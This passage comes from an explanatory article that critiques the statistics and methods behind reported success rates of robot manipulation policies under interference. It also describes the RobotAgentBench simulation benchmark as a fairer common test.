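Lei and colleagues don't state how many attempts they made with interference. They report 14 success rates under changed conditions, five of them with interference, and all 14 are multiples of 10%. This would fit ten attempts per rate. If so, the five rates with interference amount to 48 successes in 50 attempts, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

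For a single task, ten successes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. The "100%" in the undisturbed column is based on at least 50 attempts per task, but the "100%" in the disturbed column may be based on only ten. The table therefore can't establish that interference had no effect on the robots' success rates, though it does show that any reduction was probably not large.

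Small differences take many attempts to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 62% to 53%, Chen and colleagues would need about 470 attempts with interference and 470 without. At their usual 20 attempts per task, that is 24 tasks in each condition. To detect the one-point loss from changed lighting, they would need about 37,000 attempts in each condition. The change in lighting may well have had no effect on the robot, or a slightly larger effect than unfamiliar objects had.

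### Why 96% does not beat 53%

The three methods can't be ranked by their success rates under disturbance, because the rates measure different things. One robot folded a towel after hundreds of practice attempts, while another tried something it had seen once on video. The interference also differed. A block dragged across a table stays intact and in view, but a banknote may crumple.

It is also unclear how severe the interference was. For the nut, Lei and colleagues give the duration, up to four seconds, but not the force. Yu and colleagues don't report how far the person moved anything. Any of these rates could have been higher with gentler interference or lower with rougher interference.

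Time limits also affect success rates. During training, Yu and colleagues' robots had about 17 seconds to place an orange and 50 seconds to insert the banknotes. If the same limits applied to the disturbed attempts, a robot that lost ten seconds to interference could fail even though it was recovering well, and might have succeeded more often with twice the time.

The choice of tasks can also raise an average. Lei and colleagues interfered with four of their eight tasks. They left out pouring, where one tug on the cup could cause a spill the robot couldn't undo, and bowling, where the robot can't correct anything after releasing the stone. They may have had good practical reasons for this, but the 96% applies only to the four tasks in which they interfered.

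In all three experiments, researchers tested their own systems, so they had an interest in a good result. They also decided what to disturb and what counted as a success. Chen's team includes employees of X Square Robot, a robot company. The other two experiments are not independent, because several people worked on both, including Kun Lei, Dongjie Yu and Huazhe Xu. They deserve credit for publishing rates as low as 40% and 50%, which a company would probably leave out of a video.

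### One test for many robots

A fairer comparison would give every system the same tasks and the same interference. In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) built such a test in simulation. They measured and photographed a room in a real home, reconstructed it in software, and rearranged it into 50 layouts. There, a simulated two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, does chores such as fetching food from a refrigerator and heating it in a microwave.

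In six of the tests, a person interferes or the lighting changes while the robot is working. In one, the coffee machine moves while the robot is pouring beans into it. This combines two difficulties discussed above, because the target moves late in the action and the robot can't undo a spill.

Five other tests begin after something has gone wrong. For example, the robot has missed its grasp or knocked an object over, and it has to notice the problem and finish the job. These tests resemble the middle condition in the cup example, since the robot starts in the changed scene and nothing unexpected happens during the attempt. If both sets of tests used the same tasks and changes, the difference in results would show how much the timing of a change affects performance.

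Mao and colleagues tested 11 existing policies this way, most of them built by other groups, as well as several systems in which a language model plans the work and checks the results. This removes much of the worry about researchers testing only their own robots, but not all of it, because the team also released a version of one of the tested policies with the benchmark.

The benchmark runs 30 different versions of each task. If a robot passed half of them, the 95% interval would run from 33% to 67%, compared with 24% to 76% for five passes in ten attempts. Pooling all six disturbed tests would narrow it to about seven percentage points either way. But the pooled average would mix human intervention with changes in lighting, and Chen and colleagues' robot lost nine points to human intervention and only one to lighting.

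The disturbed tests are also scored on progress rather than pass or fail. A robot that picks up the beans and carries them to the coffee machine earns some credit even if it then pours them on the counter. This helps engineers see where the robot went wrong. But a score of 60% could mean that the robot finishes the job six times out of ten, or that it always gets a little more than halfway.

Mao and colleagues also ran trials in the real home. The robots did worse there than in simulation, but the ranking of the systems stayed broadly the same. The simulated scores are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for predicting how often one would succeed in a real kitchen.
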